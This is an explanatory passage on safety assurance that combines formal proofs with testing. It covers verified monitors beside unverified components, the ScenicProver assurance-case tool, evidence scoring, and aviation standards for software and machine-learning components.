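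For one component, Littlewood and Rushby correctly multiply the probability that it is imperfect (q) by its failure rate *if* it is imperfect (g). This product is q·g in the combined estimate. The tester has to estimate g assuming that the proof's claim is false.

Tests can do this only if they would reveal that the claim was false. Safety engineers call an argument with two separate lines of evidence "two-legged". Such an argument is weak when the same flaw affects both legs. Suppose each leg has a 5 per cent chance of being unsound. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both legs are unsound is 0.25 per cent. If half the flaws in the first leg also affect the second, the chance is 2.5 per cent.

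In the filter, the most likely flaw shared by the specification and the tests is a misread requirement, like the refund rule that excluded exactly $500. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the specification and the expected test results contain the same misreading, and that it affects 1 per cent of requests. That adds 1 in 100,000 to the expected failure rate, ten times as much as failures within the proof's conditions add in the first row of the table. Running more tests with the same expected results will not reduce this risk, but tests written by a second author might.

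### A verified monitor beside an unverified component

An aircraft in flight cannot simply shut down like a reactor. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to systems in which a complicated component does the work and a simple, formally verified monitor raises an alarm if it behaves unsafely. The same arrangement suits a neural network that is too large to verify. The rate of undetected failures is at most:

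M + F × P

F is the component's failure rate, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures in anything the component and monitor share, such as a sensor. Suppose a network behaves unsafely once in 1,000 hours and P is 0.001. If the network and monitor share nothing, at most one failure in a million hours goes undetected. If both depend on a camera that fails once in 10,000 hours, undetected failures may be about a hundred times as frequent, and proving more about the monitor will not reduce that rate.

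A monitor can also cause an accident by raising a false alarm. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor that checked whether flight data was plausible treated a roll of more than 40 degrees per second as a sign that the data connection had failed. But the aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast. The monitor reset the connection, and the main cockpit displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor had done what its designers specified, so a proof that it met its specification would have succeeded.

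Littlewood and Rushby conclude that engineers should take the properties to monitor from the safety argument for the whole system rather than from the requirements of one component. In 2005 an Airbus A340 lost two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent unit could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel-control computers had failed. A monitor that checked how the fuel was spread between the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier.

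### How an assurance case connects the evidence

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on a proof, a set of tests or an open assumption. When an assumption fails, engineers can use the case to see which claims depend on it.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that constructs such a case and calculates a probability for its main claim. The first example is a simulated car that brakes automatically to keep its distance from the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings.

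Each part of the car has a *contract*, which states what the part guarantees and under what assumptions. The radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera guarantees nothing. The car uses the middle of the three readings. When the radar and the laser are both accurate to within some error, the middle reading is accurate to within the same error, whatever the camera reports. For example, if the true distance is 20 metres and the radar reads 20.3, the laser 19.8 and the camera 90, then the car uses 20.3. Vin and colleagues proved in Lean that the middle reading has this property and that the controller brakes fully when the measured distance is too short.

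The sensor guarantees hold in 35 per cent of the simulated situations, so the tool uses all its tests of the distance measurement on the other 65 per cent. Full braking is assumed to slow the car as expected at least 99 per cent of the time.

To combine two claims, the tool adds their maximum failure rates. If one claim holds in at least 96 per cent of cases and another in at least 99 per cent, both hold in at least 95 per cent, even if their failures never coincide. The tool multiplies the confidence levels, so two results at 99.9 per cent confidence give a combined result at 99.8 per cent.

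| Example | Share that needs no simulation | Guarantee after 8 hours, tests alone | Guarantee after 8 hours, proofs and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Drone flying along a wall in wind | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

For the car, 15 minutes of simulation with the proofs gave a stronger guarantee than 8 hours without them. For the drone, the proofs cut the possible failure rate from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent, roughly in proportion to the share of flights that still needed simulation. A person took a long time to write the proofs for the car. Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes, and Lean checked them against statements that ScenicProver had generated from the contracts.

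Vin and colleagues offer these as simplified demonstrations, since a guarantee of 94.59 per cent would be far too low for a real car. The assumptions behind the percentages matter more. The tool treats the manufacturers' sensor guarantees as certain and requires all the evidence to be independent. The result also holds only for the simulated car. If rain interferes with a laser less in the simulator than it does in reality, the figure for a real car could be lower, and the calculation would not show this. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality for later work.

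An assurance case also has to change when the system does. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Software rewrites part of the argument whenever certain verification results change. In planned later stages, monitors would check the robot's assumptions while it is in service, and a violation of any assumption would reopen every claim that depends on it. The team has so far built only the part that operates before deployment.

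### One score or several kinds of evidence

Abeywickrama and colleagues also propose attaching a confidence score to each claim and reopening the claim if its score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues argued against merging evidence in this way. They wrote that proofs, statistical tests, simulations, field observations and records of interventions differ fundamentally in strength and "should not be collapsed into a single confidence score". They want each piece of evidence recorded with its assumptions and limits. A team that replaces one model could then redo only the affected parts of the argument.

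Tan reaches a similar position and applies it to the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. The project divides the work into 17 units and gives each its own rule for accepting a result. An AI-written program for the part's geometry passed all 23 of its required fixed checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked good, but the rules required evidence that they would stay the same on a finer computational grid, and the analysis had not shown this. The stress criteria therefore did not pass, and an engineer had to judge them. If the project had used a single score, the 23 passed checks and a low stress figure could easily have outweighed the missing evidence.

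There is still a good case for calculating, because a list of evidence without numbers gives little help in deciding whether to deploy the filter or where to direct the next thousand tests. In the combined estimate, nearly all the expected failures came from 2 per cent of requests, which few people would have guessed from a report of one complete proof and 10,200 passed tests.

The objection applies mainly to publishing the total by itself. An expected failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could describe the filter with a proof and 200 tests of its error handling, or a filter with no proof and 10,000 tests. The first team should test requests with missing fields, while the second might do better to start on a proof. A report that gives p, q and both test counts lets readers tell these cases apart and substitute a different value for q. It should also specify what q includes. Tan distinguishes the soundness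 of a verifier from the fidelity of the formal specification to the requirement, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### What the rules allow

Aviation has the most developed rules on replacing tests with proofs. DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software, and DO-333 is its supplement on formal methods. Under DO-333, a developer may use proofs in place of some reviews and tests but must still run tests on the target computer. Tests have the same role in the combined estimate, where they check whether the proof's claim holds for the deployed system.

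A verifier used this way becomes part of the evidence, so its reliability matters. A companion standard, DO-330, defines how to qualify such tools. According to Tan, the level of qualification depends on the tool's possible effect on the software and how critical that software is. Littlewood and Rushby also point to aircraft guidance that accepts a verified-monitor design, in which a system that needs Level A, the highest level of assurance, can consist of a working channel at Level C and a monitor at Level A.

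These rules suit software in which engineers can trace requirements to particular pieces of code, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. In a 2023 report called ForMuLA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied what formal methods could contribute, using the example of a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, from the same year, sets out a method for using formal techniques to assess a network's robustness, which is only one of the properties a network needs.

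EASA's fuller guidance is a 2024 concept paper that distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that works in a team with one, and describes a process for assuring the learning itself. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on proposed rules for trustworthy AI. The planned industry standard for developing machine-learning components, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, was still a draft when Tan described it in October 2026.
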